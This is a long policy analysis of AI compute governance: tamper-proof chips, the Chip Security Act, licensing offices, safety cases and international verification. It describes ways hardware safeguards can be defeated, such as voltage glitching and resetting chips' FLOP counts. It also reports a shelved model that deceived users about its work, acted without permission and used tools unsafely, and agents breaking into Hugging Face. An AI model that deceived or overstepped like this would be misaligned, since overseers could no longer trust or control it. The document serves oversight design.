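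Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major independent project to develop a working system would cost between $10 million and $100 million. That is small compared with the cost of a frontier data centre. Their figures for the system's four parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them into one product. Using the system may cost more than developing it. As a rough guide, they would consider an added cost of 1 to 2 per cent of a data centre's price a significant burden in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required the system, and 20 per cent if political leaders strongly supported it. These percentages are what they think buyers might tolerate, and the actual cost could be higher.

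Technicians also can't replace a faulty part in an enclosure that destroys its contents when someone opens it, and parts fail often in large training runs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Data centres could install spare chips inside each enclosure, but they would have to pay for hardware they might not need.

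### The Chip Security Act

The first check of this kind that US law requires will probably be on a chip's location. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers diverting advanced chips to China, and a House committee approved a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main requirement. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them.

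The mechanism can be outside the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill specifies only "periodic" inspections. An operator who knows the date can bring chips back to the data centre for the inspector to count. This is a good point, but the Commerce Department could largely solve the problem by requiring random visits or signals.

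The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, had told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Soon afterwards, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its own location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The announcement makes it hard to argue that the technology is infeasible, but it doesn't show how well the technology would resist a determined smuggler.

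The bill had not become law by early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve its inclusion, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that the head of an AI safety advocacy group saw up to a 65 per cent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass.

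If the bill passes, it will help enforce the export rules that depend on where a chip is. It won't check what anyone trains or runs on the chips, and it will apply only to chips that leave the United States or move within or between other countries.

### Is a violation physically impossible?

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that breaking the rules on provably compliant hardware would be "provably physically impossible", and they compare its guarantees to the laws of physics. They argue in part that a computer has only a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They conclude that only a system with a proof can be secure against a very capable attacker.

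This argument applies to the mathematical description of a computer, but an attacker can also interfere with the physical object. In one common attack, someone replaces a chip's firmware and then changes the voltage just as the chip checks the signature, which can make the chip accept a false one. A proof that the checking program is correct would still be valid, but it assumes that the circuit executes every instruction, and the attack makes that assumption false. Designers can repeat the check and compare the results, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule out other physical attacks.

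Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing the hardware could introduce subtle weaknesses, particularly in complex components that are hard to verify formally. For example, an enclosure might be vulnerable to one type of laser. They also think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, though they can't say what it would cost per device. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list a provable method of detecting tampering among the unsolved problems, so their claim describes a goal rather than a property of any existing chip.

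Hardware that can be broken into can still be useful if breaking in costs too much. Suppose that breaking into one chip's enclosure costs $20,000. An unlicensed training run that needed 10,000 chips would then cost $200 million in break-ins alone and involve many people who might reveal it. Stealing a model's weights, however, might require breaking into only one device. The same enclosure could therefore be strong enough to enforce a training limit but far too weak to protect the weights of a dangerous model.

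Inspections have a similar limitation. If a developer has tampered with 100 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the altered chips, but the chance falls to 3 per cent if the developer has tampered with only one.

### Chips already sold

New hardware doesn't change the chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading designs, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The reports set a target of large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

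Retrofitting could be faster. Data moving between servers already passes through each chip's network card, which an operator can replace without altering the chip. Petrie and Aarne think a modified card could be ready in two to four years if it proves easy to integrate. Seals and cameras could protect it in the meantime. But the owner has to cooperate, so this would work for a company under inspection and not for a smuggler.

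Old chips also remain dangerous after they stop being useful at the frontier. A cluster of 758 ordinary H100s could still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year. Huawei also has no obligation to adopt an American or British design. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG can govern only the most compute-intensive AI. Their best reply is that models trained on flexHEG chips could stay on them, so owners of other hardware would have to train their own. This would delay the spread of the strongest models, but it would not help against open weights or older methods that someone can repeat with fewer chips.

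### Backdoors and the off-switch

A processor that can read and block everything an AI chip does would be a valuable target. A government or manufacturer could add a backdoor to spy on developers, or to disable a rival's chips during a conflict. Petrie and Aarne also mention subtler sabotage, in which altered chips make occasional errors that slow research.

They would publish the design and let outside experts take apart random samples of finished chips to check that they match it. Each device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, so that two could outvote a compromised third. They acknowledge that using more manufacturers also gives a saboteur more opportunities. These measures should make it much riskier for a saboteur to add a hidden backdoor, but buyers can't check the chips they use this way, because taking a chip apart destroys it.

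Attackers could also misuse the tamper response by triggering self-destruction to disable hardware, as Tegmark and Omohundro warn. The flexHEG design separates the tamper sensors and the destruction mechanism from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger destruction over a network, though someone inside the building could still do so with a drill.

Licences act as an off-switch because a regulator can stop chips by not renewing them, so no hidden switch is needed. Weekly licences would let a regulator stop the example training run within seven days, but an attack that kept the licensing body offline for seven days would stop every chip that depended on it. A government could also refuse to renew licences for political reasons. Accepting a licence from any one of several governments would reduce both dangers, but a developer refused by one government could go to another.

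Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset", a limited set of uses that remain possible after a licence expires. For example, small clusters could keep working, as could programs that the authorities had signed as safe. A certified controller for the power grid would be an obvious candidate, since a lapsed licence should not cause a blackout. But owners would have little reason to install an update that restricted these permanent rights, so authorities could not reliably correct a mistake in them. If engineers later found that the world model behind the grid certificate was wrong, the chip would still allow the controller to run.

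## Licensing an AI system on the evidence of a guarantee

A chip can check a proof, but people have to decide which proofs justify a licence, and withdraw the licence if the world model turns out to be wrong. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not assign this job to anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to demonstrate safety once a system's risk or capability passes some threshold. A national licensing office is the natural candidate to judge these demonstrations.

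### From a certificate to a permission

The office would have eight tasks, roughly in this order.

| Task | Mechanical or judgement | Staff | Access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerable risk | Judgement, mainly political | Elected officials, risk analysts | Accident records, public hearings | Set a binding limit |
| Approve the specification | Judgement | Engineers from the field, lawyers | Formal and plain-language versions | Refuse it or add clauses |
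| Challenge the world model | Judgement | Modellers, field engineers, a red team | The model, its data and the site | Demand data, including from other companies |
| Check the proof | Mechanical | A few specialists in formal methods | The proof and the system it describes | Reject an incomplete file |
| Confirm which system is running | Partly mechanical | Inspectors, hardware specialists | Signed records from the chips, the wiring | Enter without notice |
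| Grant a licence with a scope and expiry date | Judgement | Licensing officers, lawyers | The whole file | Prohibit use without a licence |
| Monitor | Alarms are mechanical, interpreting them is not | Engineers on call | Live measurements, incident reports | Require prompt reports |
| Withdraw the licence | Judgement, sometimes within hours | An official on call | The same measurements | Suspend first, hear the appeal later |

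Only proof checking can run without human judgement, so better AI would not make the office much smaller. It would probably bring more applicants with valid proofs, and people would have to review a specification and a world model for each one.

### Setting a limit on risk

A government can state the risk it accepts by setting a maximum yearly frequency for harm of each size. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a societal risk curve. For power cuts, it might accept one town losing power once every ten years, but the whole country only once every 1,000 years. Analysts can estimate what each level of risk would cost, but choosing one is a political decision.

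Aircraft regulators have turned such a choice into a number that engineers can use. The European guidance on aircraft systems, AMC 25.1309, starts from history. Serious accidents happened about once every million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The guidance asks new designs to do no worse, so system failures may cause at most one serious accident every ten million hours. It then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, a figure it describes as arbitrary, and divides the allowance equally:

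10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure.

An AI licensing office could divide a national limit in the same way. Suppose a government accepts one serious breach of the power grid's limits per century from learned controllers, and expects ten such controllers to be running. Each controller may then cause one breach in 1,000 years, which is a chance of about 2.7 in a million per day. If a certificate bounds the chance at one in a million per day, the remaining 1.7 in a million, which is too small to confirm by observation, has to cover breaches that happen because one of the proof's assumptions fails, such as that the world model is accurate or that nobody can bypass the gatekeeper.

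Aircraft regulators have the same difficulty with software. Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether the chance of a programming error is below one in a billion, so regulators instead require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would do more damage. An AI licensing office would probably have to do something similar, setting a numerical limit on risk for what the proof covers and engineering requirements for the rest. If that limit is one in a million, the office should not tell the public that this is the risk of the whole system.

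A limit can also be relative. Ammann mentions specifications that cap the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If the conventional controller causes a breach every 20 years, a replacement that causes one every 100 years would be a clear improvement, even though it exceeds the limit of one in 1,000. But a relative limit is lenient where existing practice is poor.

Any explicit limit will be controversial. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had shown US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. Critics complained that the draft allowed technology companies to dictate how many deaths were acceptable. A legislature that set the limit openly would answer the part of this complaint that concerns who chooses it.

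### Reviewing the specification, the model and the proof

Specifications also contain political choices. If demand for power exceeds supply, someone has to be cut off first, and an engineer has no special authority to choose between a steelworks and a suburb. Ammann wants the people affected to regard specifications as legitimate. She is interested in ways for them to deliberate over acceptable risks, and in bargaining methods that combine their preferences. Since few people can debate a formula, she also wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and counterexamples. A resident could then object to a particular power cut the formula would allow.

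The world model is the hardest part to review because a reviewer who reads only the applicant's model will tend to notice its mistakes but miss the effects it omits. The office could reduce this problem by having a second team list everything that might affect the system before opening the applicant's file. The team would need field engineers who know the site, and the right to obtain data from companies that have not applied for a license.

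Checking the proof takes far less work. Ammann wants proofs to keep their value as evidence when they move between organisations, even if a developer has to keep some information private. A developer could show that its secret weights meet a specification by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This wouldn't help with the world model, which reviewers can't challenge unless they can read it.

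Aircraft regulators issue a type certificate for a design, then require a separate certificate of airworthiness for each aircraft. An AI licence needs the same separation between the design and the individual system. Attestation can link the approved weights to a particular chip, but an inspector still has to check the wiring.

### An application for the grid controller

Suppose a grid operator applies for a licence to use a learned controller. It submits the controller, a conventional backup, the specification, the world model and a certificate that the chance of a breach is at most one in a million per day. The government's limit is 2.7 in a million. The office approves the specification after adding a clause on who loses power first, and its computers confirm the proof within an hour.

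The world model treats demand as independent of what the controller does. Based on five years of measurements, it also assumes that demand never changes by more than 400 megawatts in five minutes. But the review team has listed the equipment connected to the grid, and the list includes 200,000 electric cars with chargers that recently began to switch on automatically when power gets cheap. The controller influences the price by choosing which power stations run. Each charger draws seven kilowatts, so if half the cars start charging within the same five minutes, demand rises by

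100,000 × 7 kW = 700 MW.

The office orders the charging companies to hand over their records, which show smaller jumps of this kind on several evenings. It refuses the licence because the world model omits an effect of the controller's own actions, even though the proof is valid. The office publishes its reasons and says what evidence would change its decision.

The operator first tries to cover the worst case, in which all 200,000 cars start charging at once. That adds 1,400 megawatts, and the controller fails verification. The operator then persuades the charging companies to make each car wait for a random time of up to 30 minutes. This spreads the increase over six five-minute periods, adding about 233 megawatts in each, so the largest total change is about 633 megawatts. The verifier certifies the controller for changes of up to 700 megawatts and bounds the chance of a breach at 1.5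 in a million per day, which is still within the limit.

The office grants a licence for these weights, on this grid, with this backup and the random delay in place. The licence lasts 12 months because the number of cars is growing by 2 per cent a month. Changes of up to 700 megawatts leave room for about 257,000 cars, and the number will reach about 254,000 after 12 months and pass 257,000 in the 13th.

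Eight months later, a charging company tests an update that removes the delay from a tenth of its cars. Demand leaves the predicted range three times in one evening. Under the licence, the operator has to switch to the backup and report to the office by morning. The office suspends the licence that day and holds a hearing a week later. It withdraws the licence because the operator can't prevent charging companies from changing their software. To get a new one, the operator needs either binding contracts with these companies or a controller that can manage without the delay.

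The omission in this example was easier for the office to find because the missing effect had already left traces in the records. If the cars had been due to arrive the following year, the reviewers might have missed them. A review can find omissions but can't show that none remain, so the licence needs monitoring and an expiry date even when everyone is satisfied with the proof.

### Safety cases until proofs exist

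Nobody can yet write the specification or the world model that such an application needs for a general-purpose model. The office would have to accept weaker evidence, and the leading candidate is a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Nuclear operators need them to build and run power plants. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including for deployment within the company.

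Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers. It might argue that filters block such requests, that the model gives little useful help when a request gets through, and that staff would notice an attack in time to close the account. Test results and red-team reports would support each step. A computer can check a formal proof, but in a safety case like this one, a person has to decide whether a result such as 1,000 failed attempts to get past the filters is enough evidence.

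OpenAI adopted the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

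The most useful parts of the guidelines concern who may object. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a colleague outside the team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to test the claims. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, training stops automatically, and the company has to be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.

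The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers this far better than current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about arguments that answer a list of known dangers one by one. Such a list can omit a danger, as in the grid application, but here there is no world model in which to look for the omission. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

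According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. An internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review the decisions. Only people inside the organisation can veto these moves, so OpenAI produces evidence that would suit a licence application, but there is no licensing body to assess it.

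Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such an office could develop in stages. Companies that already notify the government of large training runs would begin submitting a structured case that each run is acceptably safe. Later, regulators might have to approve runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Regulators would also audit data centres and decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models. Companies that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Belfield expects the added burden to be small because companies already plan these runs carefully. That may be true of the paperwork, but companies would also face a new risk that the regulator refuses approval.

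A safety case for training also has to predict what the model will be able to do, since the model doesn't exist yet. The office could approve a run in stages and require a new case whenever tests show abilities that the previous case didn't predict.

### What outside bodies can do in late 2026

Existing rules and promises cover parts of this work.

| | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who examines the evidence | Permission needed in advance | Who outside the company can stop a model |
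|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly the developer | The developer; the Commission can evaluate models | No | The Commission can restrict market access |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, in its own framework | The developer, which publishes a summary | No, though New York requires registration | Nobody on safety grounds alone; the states can fine |
| White House accord | The developer | An external auditor | No | Nobody |
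| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | Outsiders with employee-level access | No | Nobody |

The European Commission comes closest to a licensing office. It does not approve models in advance, but it could in effect forbid one after the developer has built it.

Under the two state laws, developers mostly follow their own plans. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice, but it still used its own Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

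In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could do much of the reviewing, but because the accord is voluntary, a company could ignore findings it disliked. Embedded evaluators have better access. Anthropic promised to give outsiders permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and has begun to do so. These evaluators may be well placed to notice a missing effect or a switched model, but they have no power to stop anything.

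The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, may lack the staff for a larger role. ETV Bharat reports doubts within the industry about its expertise and funding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first sought federal oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026).

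SAFA, the AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up, would support testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Its founders had not settled who would have to join or whether it would test models itself. Accrediting auditors would help a licensing office, which could use the same auditors. But SAFA would have no government regulator above it, unlike FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which works under a regulator with legal powers.

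On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to fill more of these gaps. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and that the government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. Developers would assess risks before internal training and use as well as before release. States could still pass stricter laws.

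OpenAI responded within hours with its own proposal: companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves enforcement and the role of governments open. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from longer reasoning. For the same reasons, it would make a poor licensing test.

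*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, although Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and might revive it. Some people are already turning to the courts. Florida's attorney general, for example, requested an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. A judge could halt development this way but would have no specification, world model or technical staff to help decide when it could resume.

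### Pauses that companies choose

Without a licensing office, developers decide for themselves when to stop. Their safety policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. For example, under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

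OpenAI has made some expensive decisions under this arrangement. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, and that its new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored.

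In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, its head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for later versions.

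A licensing office would probably have refused this model too, so voluntary judgement worked here. But outsiders know about the results because OpenAI chose to describe them, and they can't tell what results would have obliged OpenAI to stop. Altman presented the decision as a normal choice not to ship a model that would have been bad for users. A company using the same commercial reasoning could release a model that users liked but that endangered other people.

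A developer's promises can change. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In November, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

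The delay was a real sacrifice that no law required, but Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. The company also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing this wait to a control rod in a reactor. The difference between 14 days and 60 gives some indication of how much even a willing company will do without a legal requirement.

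Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Some politicians think his proposals fall short. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Under such a ban, the licensing office would have to refuse some applications regardless of the evidence.

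### Capture, delay and misplaced confidence

An office that licenses a few very rich companies may come to serve them. This regulatory capture is likely in AI because most people who can challenge a frontier developer's evidence have worked for one or might like to. A similar conflict of interest arose in aircraft certification, where the US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety review of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly counter a fault in a new flight-control function, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee criticised both the conflict of interest and the assumption about pilots. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, that assumption was in effect an error in the world model.

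The office can reduce this danger by assigning reviewers itself and paying them from a levy on all applicants, so that no developer chooses or pays its own examiner. Publishing refusals and world models would let rivals and academics look for omissions too. These measures would not stop a government from appointing friendly officials. Letting outsiders challenge a licence in court would help only if judges could get independent technical advice.

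Any review delays deployment. Suppose the conventional grid controller causes a breach every 20 years and the new one would cause one every 1,000. Keeping the conventional controller during a six-month review then adds about 0.025 expected breaches. If one application in ten contains a hidden omission that would cause a breach, and the review finds it, the review prevents 0.1 expected breaches and is worth the delay. If only one in 100 does, the review prevents just 0.01, and the office should use a shorter review with closer monitoring.

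Frontier models change much faster than grids. GPT-6.1 Astra was due to follow its predecessor within about two months, so if every version needed a 90-day review, each model would be out of date before anyone could use it. If the proof covers a gatekeeper and not the network behind it, the operator can replace the network without a new review. A general-purpose model on open sale has no such gatekeeper, so the delay is unavoidable, though Amodei and others would regard some of it as a benefit.

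Licensing may also entrench large firms. If preparing an application costs £5 million, a company with £10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it, while a start-up with £20 million spends a quarter. 李 reports fears that SAFA will create a similar barrier for smaller competitors, especially developers of open-source models. The office could lower the cost by maintaining one public world model of the grid for all applicants to use, and ARIA's open-source tools might help. But if the shared model had left out the electric cars, every controller on the grid would have had the same flaw. The office should therefore require some applicants to use an independent model and cover the cost itself.

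A licence might make people less careful. An operator with an official certificate may stop testing its backup, and a customer may assume that the same controller is safe on another grid. The licence can require regular tests of the backup and list its assumptions in plain language. According to InfoCom, Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. This condition is sensible because it gives the operator a reason to report the electric cars before a reviewer finds them.

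## Agreements between states on training and deployment

A licensing office can refuse a developer only within its own country. Suppose it turns down a company that wants to train the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. The company can rent 10,000 H100s in a country with no licensing law and finish training in about 35 days. The weights take up 400 gigabytes, so it can send them home over a one-gigabit connection in under an hour, or publish them. The office may be able to punish the company, but it can't protect its citizens from a cyberattack that starts abroad.

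Strict licensing is also harder to defend at home if rival states have nothing similar. A state that accepts limits will therefore want evidence that:

- other states' declared training runs follow the agreed rules;
- the systems they use are the ones that passed review;
- the weights of dangerous models stay on approved machines;
- nobody is running an undeclared project.

### What a shared proof can settle

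Dalrymple and colleagues claim that rivals can check safety certificates with little trust in one another. This is most convincing when certificates are compared with test results. If American engineers report that a grid controller passed 10,000 tests, Chinese engineers have to trust that the report includes every failure, whereas they could run a proof through a checker they wrote themselves.

The two states would still have to agree on the specification and the world model. This should be manageable for a power grid, since the physics is the same everywhere. It would be much harder for a system that is supposed to be useless for cyberattacks, because an accurate world model would have to describe each state's weaknesses.

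A state could also provide flawless proofs for 100 declared systems while secretly training another. Proofs about the declared systems cannot rule this out, so inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the state's chips. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 10,000 could train the example model in 35 days. If inspectors account for 99.9 per cent, the missing 1,000 would need almost a year.

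In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the international volume of the flexHEG proposal for sealed AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a partial shortcut, which is to check that every public model matches a declared training run. If they all match, no public model came from a secret run. Aarne and Petrie doubt that companies would spend huge sums on a model they could never release. That argument is weaker for governments, which often pay for secret technology, and for companies that use their best models for their own research. Frontier models can already exist without a public release, since OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and then shelved it.

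### Institutions for a trusted chip

Aarne and Petrie propose an international body whose main jobs would be to set a standard for sealed chips, oversee their production and decide which chips are powerful enough to matter.

The standard has to satisfy states that suspect each other of planting backdoors. Such suspicions have some basis, since the US National Security Agency may have deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The body could ask designers from rival states to justify every choice to one another. If that failed, each of two blocs could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. It would also let either bloc disable the other's chips by making its own processor produce wrong outputs.

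Inspectors from each bloc would work in the factories, and the equipment would make a different design only if the body authorised it. Finished processors would go to randomly chosen testing sites, and buyers would receive a random mix of devices, so a saboteur couldn't predict where an altered batch would end up. Inspectors would also test one finished device in 1,000 very thoroughly. This would give them a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100.

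After production, the body would keep registers and make random visits.

| What the register lists | What inspectors check |
|---|---|
| Sealed AI chips | The owner still has the chip and nobody has tampered with it |
| Other powerful AI chips | The owner still has the chip and it isn't part of a large unregistered cluster |
| Data centres | They contain no unregistered AI clusters |
| Chip fabrication plants | Their production lines make no unregistered AI chips |
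| Chip-making equipment | It is still in the registered plant, on the registered production line |

The registers would begin with a census of existing chips. Aarne and Petrie expect it to cover most of them, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority and already keep records for export controls. Gaming chips would probably be exempt, since anyone who bought enough for a large cluster would attract attention. But a government could pressure companies to falsify records. China would also have to declare any chips that reached it illegally, so an accurate census might require an amnesty.

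A government could also report some chips as lost and move them to a secret data centre. If the chips need licences that are renewed regularly, the licensing authority can stop renewing the licences of missing chips. Without such licences, other states would have to find the data centre. Their intelligence agencies might notice an unexplained building in satellite images, a front company or a group of AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour.

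### How far the nuclear comparison holds

This combination of registers, inspectors and spies resembles the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Several proposals for AI borrow from both, but the comparison fits better in some respects than in others.

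| | Nuclear inspection | Inspection of AI | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Fairly well, though chips have many more ordinary uses |
| Dangerous quantity | The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as a benchmark | The computation needed falls as algorithms improve | Badly |
| Traces | Tiny particles can remain after work stops | A computation leaves no lasting trace unless the machine records it | Badly without special chips |
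| Copies | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Badly |
| Hidden sites | Before 1991, inspectors missed much of Iraq's weapons programme | A secret data centre may look like any other industrial building | Well, as a warning |
| Leaving | North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | A state could stop cooperating and keep using its chips | Well, as a warning |

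As the computation requirement falls, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. Aarne and Petrie reply that governing the frontier as it moves may be enough, because whoever has the most compute will stay ahead and can use the best models to build defences. This is plausible for software flaws but much less reassuring for engineered disease, where an old model might remain dangerous for years.

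Intelligence support for nuclear verification also has a mixed record. Aarne and Petrie cite Syria's secret reactor as a case in which intelligence agencies helped identify an undeclared site. But Israel acted on its own and bombed the building in September 2007, before inspectors could investigate, and the United States did not publicly describe it as a reactor until April 2008.

Treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles are a closer precedent for counting chips than for checking proofs, since both sides counted large objects and visited each other's bases. Nuclear inspectors have no certificate showing that a particular reactor can never contribute to a bomb, so for narrow AI systems, a proof that rivals can check at home may improve on nuclear practice. AI inspectors would probably find it harder than the IAEA does to search for secret projects.

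### Reporting violations or blocking them

States could use sealed chips in two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, the chips can run any computation, but their owners have to produce signed evidence that they followed the rules. If the evidence stops or reveals a violation, other states retaliate, perhaps by abandoning the limits too. In a ruleset agreement, the chips are built so that they cannot run computations that break the rules.

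Suppose the members ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP unless the model passes a safety check, and one government decides to ignore the ban. Under a verification agreement, it can start the run immediately, but under a ruleset agreement it first has to break the restrictions on thousands of chips or manufacture new chips without them, which gives other states time to react. The restrictions would also still apply to smuggled chips, so inspectors might not need to track ownership so closely.

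Rules enforced by chips have to be precise enough for a computer to apply, which excludes most judgements about harmful use. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which chips block the most dangerous kinds of training while states share evaluation results for other powerful models. A formal guarantee would suit chip-enforced rules better than a safety case because it doesn't need human judgement, but requiring one for general-purpose models would currently amount to banning them.

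Under a ruleset agreement, a state might also secretly find a flaw that unlocks its own chips, then refuse to approve the repair, leaving its rivals bound by rules that it could ignore. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to major states. They expect verification agreements to be more stable, because a state that discovers cheating can respond at once. This would not hold if a few hours of cheating could cause a catastrophe or give a state a decisive lead, but they did not consider that very plausible in 2025.

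### Who signs the rules

AI changes quickly, so the rules on the chips have to change too. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states or blocs act as "approvers", and all of them must sign every new version of the rules. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, so chip owners can't keep using an old one.

Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and a bloc of other states. In the second month, researchers discover a way to reset the chips' FLOP count. If all three approvers sign a repair, owners install it before the old version expires. If one approver refuses, the old version expires and every chip locks, so any approver could demand almost anything in exchange for its signature.

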